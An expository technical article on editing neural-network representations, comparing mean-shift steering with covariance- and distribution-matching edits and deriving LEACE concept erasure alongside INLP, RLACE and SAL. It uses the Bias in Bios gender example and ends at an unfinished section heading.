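# Matching Whole Distributions or Shifting Means When Editing Representations

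## What is being edited, and what can an edit match?

A neural network turns each input into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and computes its output from that vector. Researchers call this vector a representation (also an activation or an embedding), and a deep network produces one at every layer. Representation editing changes these numbers directly, either partway through the network or before a separate classifier receives them, without changing the network's weights. People use it to make language models less toxic, to stop a classifier from relying on gender, and to adapt a classifier to data from a new source.

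An edit needs labelled examples. Each label gives the value of some property of the input, called the concept, and inputs with the same value form a group. For example, toxic comments form one group and non-toxic comments another. In *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026), the groups are a model's activations when it refuses a request and when it complies. The simplest edit, a mean shift, takes the average vector of each group and adds the difference between the averages to the vectors of one group. It uses no other information about the groups. Other edits also match the groups' spread or try to match their whole distributions, which usually takes more data and computation. Whether the extra matching helps depends on how the groups differed before the edit.

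### An example: biographies, gender and profession

For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 short English biographies from Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages. Each biography is labeled with one of 28 occupations, from professor (118,400 biographies) to rapper (1,406). The first sentence names the occupation, so a classifier must predict it from the rest. The researchers used pronouns to assign one of two gender labels, and they acknowledge that this erases people who fit neither.

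Gender and occupation are correlated in these data. Women make up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set. A classifier using the words in each biography recognised 71% of the male surgeons as surgeons, but only 54.5% of the female ones. The share of a class's real members that a classifier recognises is its true positive rate (TPR) for that class, so the TPR gap for surgeons is 16.5 percentage points.

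Deleting obvious gender indicators from a text does not remove all the information about gender. After removing first names, pronouns and titles, De-Arteaga and colleagues could still train a network to predict gender with 68.2% accuracy, on a sample where chance accuracy was 50%. Some of the remaining information came from words like "husband", but so many other words correlate with gender that deleting them all was not feasible, which is one reason to edit the vectors instead of the text.

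In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) ran each biography through a language model (BERT, GPT-2 or Llama2-7b) and kept one vector from the last layer, compressing Llama2's to 768 numbers. Each biography is then a point in a high-dimensional space with two labels. Gender is the concept to edit, and profession is the task label, which a classifier should still be able to predict after the edit. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) reports that the full original dataset is no longer public and uses a version with 399,423 biographies, so counts vary slightly from paper to paper.

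### Means, covariances and maps between distributions

Write $H$ for the representation of a random biography and $c$ for a group. The group's mean and covariance are

$$\mu_c = \mathbb{E}[H \mid c], \qquad \Sigma_c = \mathbb{E}[HH^\top \mid c] - \mu_c\mu_c^\top .$$

With 768 coordinates, the mean is a list of 768 averages. The covariance is a 768 by 768 table. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries record how much each pair of coordinates rises and falls together. The table is symmetric, so it has 295,296 separate numbers to estimate.

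Both summarize a group's distribution, which is the complete account of how much of the group lies in each region of the space. A map $T$ carries distribution $P$ to distribution $Q$ if $T(x)$ is a random draw from $Q$ whenever $x$ is a random draw from $P$. Peyré's textbook *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) calls $Q$ the push-forward of $P$ and writes $T_\sharp P = Q$. The share of $Q$ inside any region then equals the share of $P$ that $T$ sends there.

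This condition constrains the group as a whole but puts little constraint on any one member. For example, a bell curve centred on zero stays the same whether we leave every number alone or flip every sign. *Statistical Convergence Rates of Optimal Transport Map Estimation between General Distributions* (2024) points out that two distributions may have no such map between them, or more than one. An edit could therefore give the women's biographies exactly the men's distribution while moving the nurses to where the surgeons used to be. Optimal transport narrows the choice to the map that moves vectors the least, measured by average squared distance.

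### What an edit can make equal

The weakest requirement is that the two groups have the same mean after the edit. A mean shift is enough to meet it.

A stricter goal is to match the covariances as well as the means. An affine edit multiplies each vector by a matrix and then adds a constant vector, and the right matrix and constant give one group the mean and covariance of the other. If both groups are Gaussian, their distributions are then identical, because a mean and covariance fully determine a Gaussian. Otherwise, the groups can still differ in skew, clustering or tails.

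An edit can also change each coordinate separately, giving it the distribution it has in the other group. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, fit a separate map per coordinate, partly because a joint map gets rapidly harder to estimate well as the number of dimensions grows. Separate maps do not account for how coordinates vary together. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, illustrate this with image pixels. They altered a photograph of a Pekinese dog so that each pixel value followed the distribution for goldfish photographs. The fur took on a reddish tint, but the picture was still recognisably a dog.

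They use Sklar's theorem to explain what matching each coordinate separately misses. By this theorem, a joint distribution consists of the separate coordinate distributions plus a function, the copula, that ties them together. In high dimensions, almost all statistics beyond the means involve several coordinates, and matching coordinates separately generally leaves those statistics unmatched.

Only the last level, equality of the full joint distributions, rules out every difference between two groups' distributions. Neither of the two middle levels implies the other. Matching each coordinate's distribution also matches its variance, but can leave the covariances between coordinates different, while matching covariances can leave the shapes of the individual distributions different. Small made-up groups of vectors, with one to three coordinates per vector, show how two groups can match in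 one property and differ in the next.

| Already equal | Still different | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread and shape | Means | −1, 1 | 4, 6 |
| Means | Variances | −1, 1 | −3, 3 |
| Means and variances | Shape of the coordinate's distribution | −1 (four times), 1 (four times) | −2, 0 (six times), 2 |
| Means and each coordinate's distribution | Covariance between coordinates | (−1, −1), (1, 1) | (−1, 1), (1, −1) |
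| Means, covariances and each coordinate's distribution | Joint distribution | (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1), (−1, −1, 1) | (−1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1), (1, 1, −1) |

Adding 5 to each number turns {−1, 1} into {4, 6}, so a mean shift is enough for that pair. Matching means does nothing for {−1, 1} and {−3, 3}, whose means are both zero; turning the first into the second requires multiplying by 3. In both three-coordinate groups, every mean is zero, every variance is one, every covariance is zero, and each coordinate is −1 or 1 equally often. An edit that matches means and covariances would therefore leave all eight vectors unchanged. Yet the groups have no vector in common, because the product of the three coordinates is always 1 in the first group and −1 in the second.

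### Probes, and what LEACE constrains

Researchers test whether a representation still carries a concept by training a probe, a classifier that tries to predict the concept from the vector. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant. A nonlinear probe, typically a small neural network, can also use products (such as the product of three coordinates above), thresholds and other combinations.

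A linear probe's average score for a group equals its score at the group's mean, so groups with equal means get equal average scores whatever the probe's weights. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear predictor beats the best constant guess if and only if all the group means are equal, a condition they call linear guardedness. The result holds for convex losses, which include the usual training objective for classifiers, but not for accuracy. For example, the groups {−1, 1} and {−3, 3} both have mean 0, so a linear probe trained in the usual way would learn nothing, but the linear rule "second group if above 2" gets three of the four cases right.

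LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) equalises the groups' means without requiring their covariances to match. Many affine edits would equalise the means, and LEACE uses the covariance of the pooled data to pick the one that changes the vectors least. Because the covariance matrix appears in its formula, LEACE is easy to mistake for a covariance-matching method. If the two groups are {−1, 1} and {−3, 3}, their variances differ but their means are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing.

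Nonlinear probes are a harder test, but they can reach high accuracy partly by memorising their training data, according to evidence reviewed in *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021). *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns that a sufficiently flexible probe may succeed because of its own power rather than the representation. This is a serious objection when the question is how a model works, because even a successful linear probe does not show that the model uses the information. It matters less when the aim is to remove information. If any probe predicts gender better than chance on biographies it has never seen, the information is still in the vectors. A failed probe is weaker evidence that the information is gone, because a better probe might have succeeded.

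Men's and women's biographies can have equal mean representations overall but unequal means among surgeons. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) therefore trains separate linear probes within each task class, in addition to a nonlinear probe on the edited representations.

### Steering, erasure and alignment

Steering moves one group's vectors onto another's so that the model behaves as if the concept had a chosen value. Singh and colleagues define a steering function as one that changes the source group's vectors and leaves the target group's unchanged. *DiMaS* (Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues, 2026) describes steering methods as different maps from a source distribution to a target distribution, with the difference in means as the simplest.

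Erasure may move both groups anywhere, as long as nothing in the edited vector reveals which group it came from. Saillenfest and Lemberger require the group distributions to be indistinguishable after the edit. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, state the same requirement as statistical independence between the edited vector and the concept. Replacing every vector with zeros would satisfy it but destroy all other information, so an erasure method also needs some rule for preserving the rest.

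Erasure and steering can conflict. Erasing toxicity from a language model might leave it unable to tell toxic text from harmless text, and Singh and colleagues note that it could then produce more toxic text. Steering is the better goal there. For gender in hiring, the two goals are nearly the same, since a map that gives men's biographies exactly the women's distribution also makes the groups indistinguishable. But this kind of steering requires knowing or guessing which group each vector belongs to, whereas LEACE applies one formula to all of them.

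Simai and colleagues consider a more demanding version of steering. They treat a representation as a function of the concept and everything else about the input, and they want the vector that the same input would have had under the other value of the concept. For a biography, this is the vector for the same career with the gender changed. Matching distributions does not guarantee this result, as the example of the misplaced nurses shows.

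In domain adaptation, the groups are sources of data. The *Bias in Bios* biographies came from sixteen web crawls made between 2014 and 2018. Suppose a classifier was trained to predict professions on the earliest crawl and now has to label the latest, where people write about themselves a little differently. Aligning the two domains means moving the vectors of one onto those of the other so that the old classifier still works. It doesn't matter if a probe can still tell the crawls apart, as long as each profession's vectors land where the classifier labels them correctly.

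### How a concept is encoded

Much of the case for mean shifts rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the hypothesis that networks represent features of the input as directions in representation space. For editing, what matters about a concept's encoding is how the groups' distributions differ. A mean shift works best when changing the concept adds the same vector to every representation. The two distributions then have the same shape but different means, so the shift matches them exactly. If changing the concept also stretches the cloud of vectors, the covariances differ too.

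Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. They list sentiment, gender and refusal among the features that researchers have found to be linear in particular models. Days of the week, however, lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, so the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, and no single vector shifts every day to the next. The choice of labels also matters. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes told white stones from black with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but reached 99% when the labels were "mine" and "yours".

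A linear probe's success is evidence about the means but not about the rest of the distribution. Rodríguez and colleagues measured individual activations in the language model Gemma2-2B and found that toxic and non-toxic sentences produced different standard deviations. In models that control robots, Khayatan and colleagues describe features such as arm speed as "linearly decodable but not linearly steerable." A linear probe could read these features from the representation, but adding a fixed vector to it did not reliably change them.

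## When is adding the difference in means the right edit?

A mean shift matches two groups exactly only if their distributions have the same shape. Real groups seldom do, so what matters is how far they depart from this condition and how much the departure costs. The edit itself is short:

$$x \;\mapsto\; x + s\,\delta, \qquad \delta = \mu_{\text{target}} - \mu_{\text{source}}$$

Here $x$ is a representation and the number $s$ sets the strength of the edit. At $s = 1$, the edit moves the source group's mean to the target group's mean. A negative $s$ moves $x$ in the opposite direction.

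### Where the vector comes from

Several steering methods use this formula and differ mainly in how they estimate $\delta$. In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues used a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They ran the model on both, subtracted one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer, multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it to the activations of the user's prompt. This amounts to estimating each group's mean from one example, so the vector also includes anything peculiar to those two prompts.

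Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduced this noise by using hundreds of pairs. Both halves of a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the answer letter that matches a behaviour, such as sycophancy, and the other with the letter that does not. They recorded the activation at the letter and averaged the differences over all pairs. This average equals the difference between the mean activations of the two groups of answered questions, so it is $\delta$ for those groups. During generation, they added $\delta$ at every position after the user's prompt.

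In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) edited the outputs of individual attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from one word to another. They took 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and trained a linear probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones. They edited only the heads with the most accurate probes. In the mean version, the vector for each head runs from the mean of the false answers to the mean of the true ones. (Another version uses the probe's weights as the direction.) The length of the shift is $\alpha\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the activations along the vector and $\alpha$ is a number the user picks, so $s = \alpha\sigma/\lVert\delta\rVert$ in the formula above.

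These methods add the vector to a representation without checking which group the representation belongs to. If both groups receive $\delta$, the gap between them doesn't change. That may be fine for steering, but it doesn't erase anything. Singh and colleagues shift only the source group, so they had to guess which vectors belong to it. For gender, they trained a small neural network that was right 96.8% of the time. For toxicity, they shifted a vector only if it was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic mean.

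Researchers also estimate the vector at different positions from those where they apply it. Singh and colleagues computed their toxicity means from the last word of complete sentences, then applied the edit at every step of generation, when the sentence is still unfinished. They suggest this mismatch as a possible reason their edits reduced toxicity less than the best existing methods.

### The cheapest way to equalise the means

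People were already steering with mean differences when Singh and colleagues gave a theoretical reason for it. They proved that, among affine edits that change only the source group and make the two means equal, adding the mean difference $\delta$ changes the vectors least in average squared distance.

A short argument is enough. Let $H$ be a random source vector, let $T$ be any edit, and let $D = T(H) - H$ be the move that the edit makes. If the edited group must have mean $\mu_{\text{target}}$, then the average of $D$ has to be $\delta$. The average squared length of a random vector is the squared length of its average plus its variance around that average, so

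$$\mathbb{E}\lVert D\rVert^2 = \lVert\delta\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert D-\delta\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the same for every edit that equalises the means. The second is zero only if every source vector moves by $\delta$. For example, adding 5 turns the group {−1, 1} into {4, 6}, with an average squared distance of 25. Sending −1 to 6 and 1 to 4 produces the same group, but the moves are 7 and 3, so the average squared distance is 29. The argument also holds when $T$ is not affine, so no nonlinear edit can equalise the means with a smaller average squared distance.

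The result takes equal means as the requirement and identifies the smallest edit that meets it, so it does not show that equal means are enough. A shift moves every source vector by the same amount, so it leaves the group's covariance, skew and clusters unchanged, and a nonlinear probe may still detect the concept from them. Singh and colleagues make this point and derive an edit that matches covariances as well as means.

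Here, the smallest edit means the one that moves the vectors least. It may not change the model's behaviour least, because a network may react strongly to a small move in one direction and hardly at all to a large move in another.

### When a shift matches the whole distribution

If the two groups have the same shape, adding $\delta$ matches them exactly. Any other map from the source distribution to the target distribution also equalises the means, so by the same equation it moves points at least as far on average as adding $\delta$ does. The mean shift is therefore the optimal transport map. This holds for any shared shape, including lopsided or clustered ones.

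*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* also derives that adding the difference in means is the optimal map between two Gaussians with equal covariances, and treats this case as the hidden assumption of steering with mean differences. If the covariances differ, the optimal map must multiply by a matrix as well as add a vector.

Unequal spreads cause the most trouble when the source group is the wider one. Suppose that on one coordinate the source has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, while the target has mean 4 and standard deviation 1, so the shift adds 4. A source value of 4, two standard deviations above the source mean and not especially rare, moves to 8, which is four standard deviations above the target mean. If the target group were Gaussian, only about one in 30,000 of its values would be that high. Rodríguez and colleagues warn that a constant shift can push activations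 outside the range that occurred in training, which can harm both the steering and the model's general performance. When the source is narrower than the target, the shifted vectors bunch up around the target mean.

### The same vector in every context

To see what a mean shift assumes about the encoding of a concept, write $h(c, z)$ for the representation of an input with concept value $c$ and everything else about it summarised as $z$. The groups are translated copies of each other if

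$$h(\text{target}, z) = h(\text{source}, z) + \delta \quad \text{for every } z,$$

and if $z$ has the same distribution in both groups. Differences in $z$ otherwise leak into the vector. Men's and women's biographies contain different mixes of professions, so the difference between their means points partly from surgeon to nurse. The pairs that Panickssery and colleagues used avoid much of this problem, because both groups contain the same questions.

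How far the linear representation hypothesis supports a constant $\delta$ depends on the version. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) distinguishes a weak version, in which some features are approximately directions, from a strong version, in which all or nearly all are. It also lists properties that a feature's direction may have, including universality, which means that the direction is the same in every context. The length can still vary. In word embeddings, for example, the step from "actress" to "actor" may be shorter than the step from "woman" to "man". An exact mean shift also needs the length to be constant, so a feature with a universal direction may still not be a translation.

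Another property is disentanglement, which means that directions for different features are perpendicular, so moving along one doesn't change the others. Braun cites a case in which steering a model towards positive sentiment also made it less likely to refuse harmful requests. A mean shift can match the two groups perfectly and still have this kind of side effect if the groups differ in both the target feature and another one.

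One argument for the hypothesis is that networks consist largely of linear operations, which can easily read and write directions. Researchers have also repeatedly found single vectors that both predict a feature and change the model's behaviour when added. As counterevidence, Braun points to small recurrent networks in which different distances along one axis represent different items rather than different amounts of the same thing. Braun considers the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformer language models but finds abundant evidence for the weak version. If Braun is right, the hypothesis alone cannot justify a mean shift for a new concept, and someone has to examine the activations first.

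### Do real groups differ only by a translation?

Rodríguez and colleagues averaged each activation over the words of a sentence and found that most activations had a distribution with a single peak. But the standard deviations differed between toxic and non-toxic text, so adding a constant cannot make the two distributions match. It is less clear how much this matters. In the same researchers' toxicity tests on Gemma2-2B, only shifting each activation worked about as well as both shifting and rescaling it.

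By contrast, *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* describes a concept's representations as forming clusters. The paper groups the last-word activations of harmful instructions in Gemma2-9B-Instruct using k-means, an algorithm that splits data into a chosen number of clusters. People could give the resulting clusters sensible labels, such as malware, fraud planning and misinformation. However, k-means returns the chosen number of clusters even when the data form a single round cloud. The labels are therefore good evidence that instructions with similar meanings have nearby vectors, but weak evidence of gaps between the clusters.

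Representations can form clusters and still have a single peak on every coordinate. Two equally large Gaussian clusters with standard deviation 1 in every direction produce two peaks along a line only if their centres are more than 2 apart on that line. In 768 dimensions, the centres can be 20 apart overall and only 0.7 apart on each coordinate, since $20/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.7$. Every coordinate then has one peak, even though the clusters have practically no overlap. The two studies also used different models and concepts, and averaging over a whole sentence could blur clusters that are visible at the last word.

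A mean shift can work even when the representations form clusters. If harmful and harmless requests formed matching clusters, and the same vector separated each pair, one shift would align them all. The shift fails if the malware cluster needs a different vector from the misinformation cluster.

Two perpendicular probes can both separate true answers from false ones better than chance even when the groups differ only by a translation. This makes another piece of evidence, from Li and colleagues, weaker than it seems. They found the direction that best separated true answers from false ones in an attention head, then trained a second probe restricted to a perpendicular direction. Because it also beat chance, they concluded that truth occupies a subspace and not just a single direction. But when some coordinates are noisier than others, the best probe does not point along $\delta$, so a perpendicular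 probe can still pick up part of the difference in means. If the groups differ only by a translation, adding $\delta$ to the false answers would reduce both probes to chance.

### Agreement between pairs, and unreliable steering

Contrast pairs allow a more direct test, because the difference within each pair should be the same if a concept adds the same vector in every context. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, checked this in Llama2-7B-Chat with 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour or attitude. For each pair, they measured the cosine similarity between its difference and the average difference, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The differences mostly pointed the same way in the datasets where steering worked best, but they were scattered in those where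 it worked worst, and some were perpendicular to the average.

The researchers measured steering by how much the model preferred the answer that matched the behaviour, before and after adding the vector at $s = 1$. They computed each vector from 250 examples and tested it on 500 others. The average preference rose, but it fell on about a third of the test questions. These reversals ranged from 3% to 50% of questions, depending on the dataset. Datasets with more agreement between pairs had larger effects and fewer reversals, as did datasets in which the two groups overlapped less along the line through their means.

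This fits earlier work by Tan, Chanin and Lynch (2024), who found in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that steering success depends mostly on the dataset and less on the model. For several concepts, they also found that the vector stopped generalising well after reasonable changes to the prompt.

Braun and colleagues also varied how they collected the activations, using seven prompt formats that differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, so some were nearly perpendicular, yet they steered about equally well on average. This suggests that much of a typical mean difference reflects the prompt format and contributes little to the steering. The vector also depends on how one samples the two groups, so a behaviour has no single true $\delta$.

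These results are correlations from one 2023 model and one kind of question. Low agreement between pairs shows that a constant vector describes the concept badly, but matching covariances or whole distributions may not do better, because the model may have no coherent representation of the behaviour to match. Braun and colleagues are unsure whether their findings carry over to edits that multiply by a matrix.

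### Why the strength has no upper limit

Setting $s = 1$ aligns the means, but in practice people often use a larger $s$. Turner and colleagues chose their coefficient by trying a grid of values, and typically ended up between 3 and 15 in absolute size. Li and colleagues also searched for the best strength by experiment, and write that they have no theoretical argument for it.

Rodríguez and colleagues define partial steering as a blend of the original vector and the fully edited one, $(1-\lambda)x + \lambda T(x)$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. If $T$ matches the whole distribution, $\lambda = 1$ is a natural end point, because the edited vectors are then distributed like the target group. If $T$ is a mean shift, the blend simplifies to the original formula, $x + \lambda\delta$, and $\lambda = 1$ guarantees only that the means match. When the researchers made Gemma2-2B write about chosen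 subjects, such as football or clouds, the subject appeared most often at a strength of about 2.5 for the mean shift and near 1 for a map that also rescaled each activation.

One reason to use a strength $s$ above 1 is that a shift moves every source vector by the same amount, so their spread stays the same. Suppose position along $\delta$ is measured on a scale where the source mean is −1 and the target mean is +1, so that $s = 1$ adds 2. A source vector that starts at −3 then only reaches −1, the original source mean. Doubling the strength brings it to +1, but also moves the average source vector to +3 and one that started at +1 to +5. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes the related criticism that adding a fixed vector ignores how much of the behaviour is already present, so the same strength can produce different results in different contexts.

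In practice, the model limits how large $s$ can be. Panickssery and colleagues narrowed their initial range of multipliers because GPT-4 and human readers both judged that larger ones made the text worse. Part of the cause is probably that transformer layers rescale their input to a standard size before using it. As $s$ grows, $s\delta$ makes up more of the sum and $x$ less, so after rescaling, all inputs become nearly the same vector and the model loses information about what it was writing. Braun notes a milder form of the problem, in which the effect of moving along a direction levels off beyond a point that depends on the model. The best strength also depends on what the user wants. Li and colleagues advise a higher setting for people who are very concerned about false answers and a lower one for people who also need helpful answers.

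## How does LEACE erase a concept, and which statistics does it match?

Unlike a mean shift, LEACE can erase a concept without known or guessed group labels for the vectors. The derivation of its formula starts from the link between equal group means and linear guardedness.

### Why equal means defeat linear predictors

Let $H$ be the representation of a random input and $\mu$ its overall mean. For each group $j$, let $p_j$ be the group's share of the inputs and $\mu_j$ its mean, and let $C_j$ be 1 for inputs in the group and 0 for the rest. Belrose and colleagues prove in *LEACE* that linear guardedness and equal group means are also equivalent to a third condition, which is that every coordinate of $H$ has zero covariance with every $C_j$. The link between the means and the covariance takes one line:

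$$\mathrm{Cov}(H, C_j) = \mathbb{E}[H C_j] - \mathbb{E}[H]\,\mathbb{E}[C_j] = p_j(\mu_j - \mu).$$

This is zero for every group exactly when every group mean equals the overall mean.

To see that equal means imply guardedness, take any linear predictor $b + Wx$ and a convex loss $L$. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss within a group is at least the loss at the group's average prediction, which is $b + W\mu_j$. If every $\mu_j$ equals $\mu$, then

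$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(b + WH,\, C)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(b + W\mu,\, C)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that always outputs $b + W\mu$. So for every linear predictor, some constant predictor does at least as well.

For the other direction, suppose that no linear predictor beats the best constant guess under cross-entropy, the loss that people use to train logistic regression. The predictor gives group $j$ the score $b_j + w_j^\top x$ and converts the scores into probabilities $q_j$. The derivative of the loss with respect to score $j$ is $q_j - C_j$. The best constant guess has $w_j = 0$ and $q_j = p_j$. If it is optimal, a small change in $w_j$ cannot lower the expected loss, so

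$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p_j - C_j)H\big] = p_j\mu - p_j\mu_j = 0,$$

and each group mean equals the overall mean. This half of the proof needs only cross-entropy. If even the best logistic regression does no better than a constant guess, there is no point in trying linear predictors with other convex losses.

*MANCE* (2026) describes LEACE as preventing any linear classifier from exceeding majority-class accuracy, but the LEACE theorem does not cover accuracy. Belrose and colleagues also show that the group means are equal exactly when every linear predictor has the same average output in each group, which they call statistical parity. The term usually means that the whole distribution of predictions is the same in each group, which is a stronger condition.

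### Whiten, project, unwhiten

An affine edit $x \mapsto Px + b$ changes the representation's covariance with the label from $\mathrm{Cov}(H, C)$ to $P\,\mathrm{Cov}(H, C)$. The edit therefore achieves linear guardedness exactly when $P$ sends every $\mu_j - \mu$ to zero. With two groups, this means $P\delta = 0$, where $\delta$ is the difference between their means.

Many matrices meet this condition, including the zero matrix. LEACE uses the one with the smallest mean squared change, $\mathbb{E}\lVert PH + b - H\rVert^2$. The best constant $b$ keeps the overall mean unchanged, so only $P$ remains to be chosen.

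That choice is easier after whitening, a change of coordinates that makes the coordinates uncorrelated with variance one. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the pooled data, the whitened vector is $U = \Sigma^{-1/2}(H - \mu)$. The original centred vector is $\Sigma^{1/2}U$, and the edited one is $AU$ with $A = P\Sigma^{1/2}$. Because $U$ is whitened, the mean squared change is the sum of the squared entries of $A - \Sigma^{1/2}$.

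The condition $P\delta = 0$ becomes $A\,\Sigma^{-1/2}\delta = 0$, so every row of $A$ has to be perpendicular to the whitened mean difference $\Sigma^{-1/2}\delta$. The closest such row to a row of $\Sigma^{1/2}$ is that same row with its component along $\Sigma^{-1/2}\delta$ removed. If $Q$ is the orthogonal projection that removes this direction, then $A = \Sigma^{1/2}Q$ and

$$P = \Sigma^{1/2}\, Q\, \Sigma^{-1/2}.$$

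Read from right to left, the formula whitens the vector, projects it and undoes the whitening. With more than two groups, $Q$ removes all the whitened differences $\Sigma^{-1/2}(\mu_j - \mu)$. Each row of $A$ is a separate problem, so giving some coordinates more weight in the total doesn't change the solution. Belrose and colleagues use this to show that the same $P$ is best for every squared distance that comes from an inner product, not just the ordinary one.

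For two groups, multiplying out the matrices gives

$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta .$$

The fraction is a score for how strongly $x$ expresses the concept. Its weights, $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, are proportional to the least-squares regression weights for predicting the label from the representation. LEACE moves each vector along $\delta$ until its score is zero.

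An orthogonal projection moves vectors at right angles to the plane where they land. LEACE is an oblique projection because it moves vectors along $\delta$ onto a plane perpendicular to $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, which usually points in a different direction from $\delta$. Earlier methods used orthogonal projections because these take a point to the nearest point of a given plane. But guardedness only requires that $P$ send $\delta$ to zero, which leaves the choice of plane open, and LEACE uses the plane that makes the average move shortest.

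### A worked example

Suppose the data are centred and have two coordinates with covariance

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the concept is correlated only with the first coordinate, so $\delta$ points along $(1, 0)$. Whitening turns $(1, 0)$ into a multiple of $(2, -1)$. Projecting that direction out leaves only multiples of $(1, 2)$, and undoing the whitening turns $(1, 2)$ into a multiple of $(0.8, 1)$. All the edited vectors therefore lie on the line through $(0.8, 1)$. Since LEACE moves vectors only along $\delta$, the second coordinate stays as it was:

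$$(x_1, x_2) \mapsto (0.8\,x_2,\; x_2).$$

The mean squared change is $\mathbb{E}[(x_1 - 0.8x_2)^2] = 1 - 1.28 + 0.64 = 0.36$. The orthogonal projection that removes $\delta$ sends $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(0, x_2)$, so its mean squared change is $\mathbb{E}[x_1^2] = 1$.

Both edits delete the first coordinate, but LEACE replaces it with $0.8x_2$, the best linear estimate of $x_1$ from $x_2$. This doesn't reintroduce covariance with the concept, because $x_2$ has none.

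### What LEACE leaves unmatched

The edit changes the groups' covariances from $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_0$ to $P\Sigma_1P^\top$ and $P\Sigma_0P^\top$, which in general still differ. The two-group formula gives the same $P$ if we replace $\Sigma$ with the average of $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_0$, weighted by group size, so the edit doesn't depend on how the two covariances differ. *MANCE* points out that a nonlinear probe can use whatever difference remains.

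Making two groups' means equal sometimes makes their whole distributions equal too. In an example from *LEACE*, one group contains the vectors (1, 2) and (−1, 0), and the other contains (1, 0) and (−1, −2). LEACE replaces the second coordinate with a copy of the first, so both groups become (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and no probe can tell them apart. This works because, within each group, the second coordinate is the first plus a constant.

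### INLP, RLACE and SAL

The earlier erasers deleted directions with orthogonal projections. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They trained a linear classifier to predict the concept, projected out the direction of its weights, and repeated both steps on what was left until linear classifiers failed. On word embeddings, accuracy at distinguishing male-biased and female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds. They concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions.

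The guardedness theorem shows that removing one direction is enough to erase linear information about two groups. INLP needs more than one round because it removes the direction of the classifier's weights, which for least squares is $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ rather than $\delta$. In the worked example, the weights point along $(1, -0.8)$. Deleting that direction leaves the line through $(0.8, 1)$, where the group means still differ, so INLP deletes that line in a second round and loses both dimensions, while LEACE keeps one.

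Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) identified this flaw for linear regression in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*. Their method, RLACE, is a game in which one player picks an orthogonal projection that removes a fixed number of directions, and the other trains the best linear predictor on what remains. They solved the game exactly for regression, where the direction to remove is the covariance between representation and label. For two groups, this covariance is proportional to $\delta$. They found no closed formula for classification, so RLACE alternates between improving the predictor and improving the projection.

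*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested projecting out the mean difference once. This hid gender in word embeddings about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less. Shao, Ziser and Cohen's Spectral Attribute Removal (SAL) extends the idea to several classes by projecting out the main directions of the covariance between representation and label. Belrose and colleagues proved that both methods achieve linear guardedness (SAL only if it removes all those directions), though they change the representations more on average than LEACE does.

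*LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form* compares LEACE with INLP and RLACE on BERT representations of the *Bias in Bios* biographies, with the two older methods removing between 1 and 100 directions. Only LEACE reduced a logistic regression's accuracy at predicting gender to chance with a small edit. RLACE came close, as expected if its solution is nearly the same, but LEACE ran about a hundred times faster. After LEACE's edit, a profession classifier lost two percentage points of accuracy.

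INLP removes more dimensions than LEACE, and the difference grows with the number of classes. Researchers sometimes erase a concept from a model's activations to find out whether the model uses it. One such experiment erased part of speech, which had 18 tags such as noun and verb. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, yet a linear classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. The layer at which erasure most harmed BERT's ability to fill in missing words also depended on the method. It was layer 6 with INLP and layer 11 with LEACE. Because INLP had deleted almost half the space, its result is weak evidence about BERT's use of part of speech.

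### Scrubbing a concept from every layer

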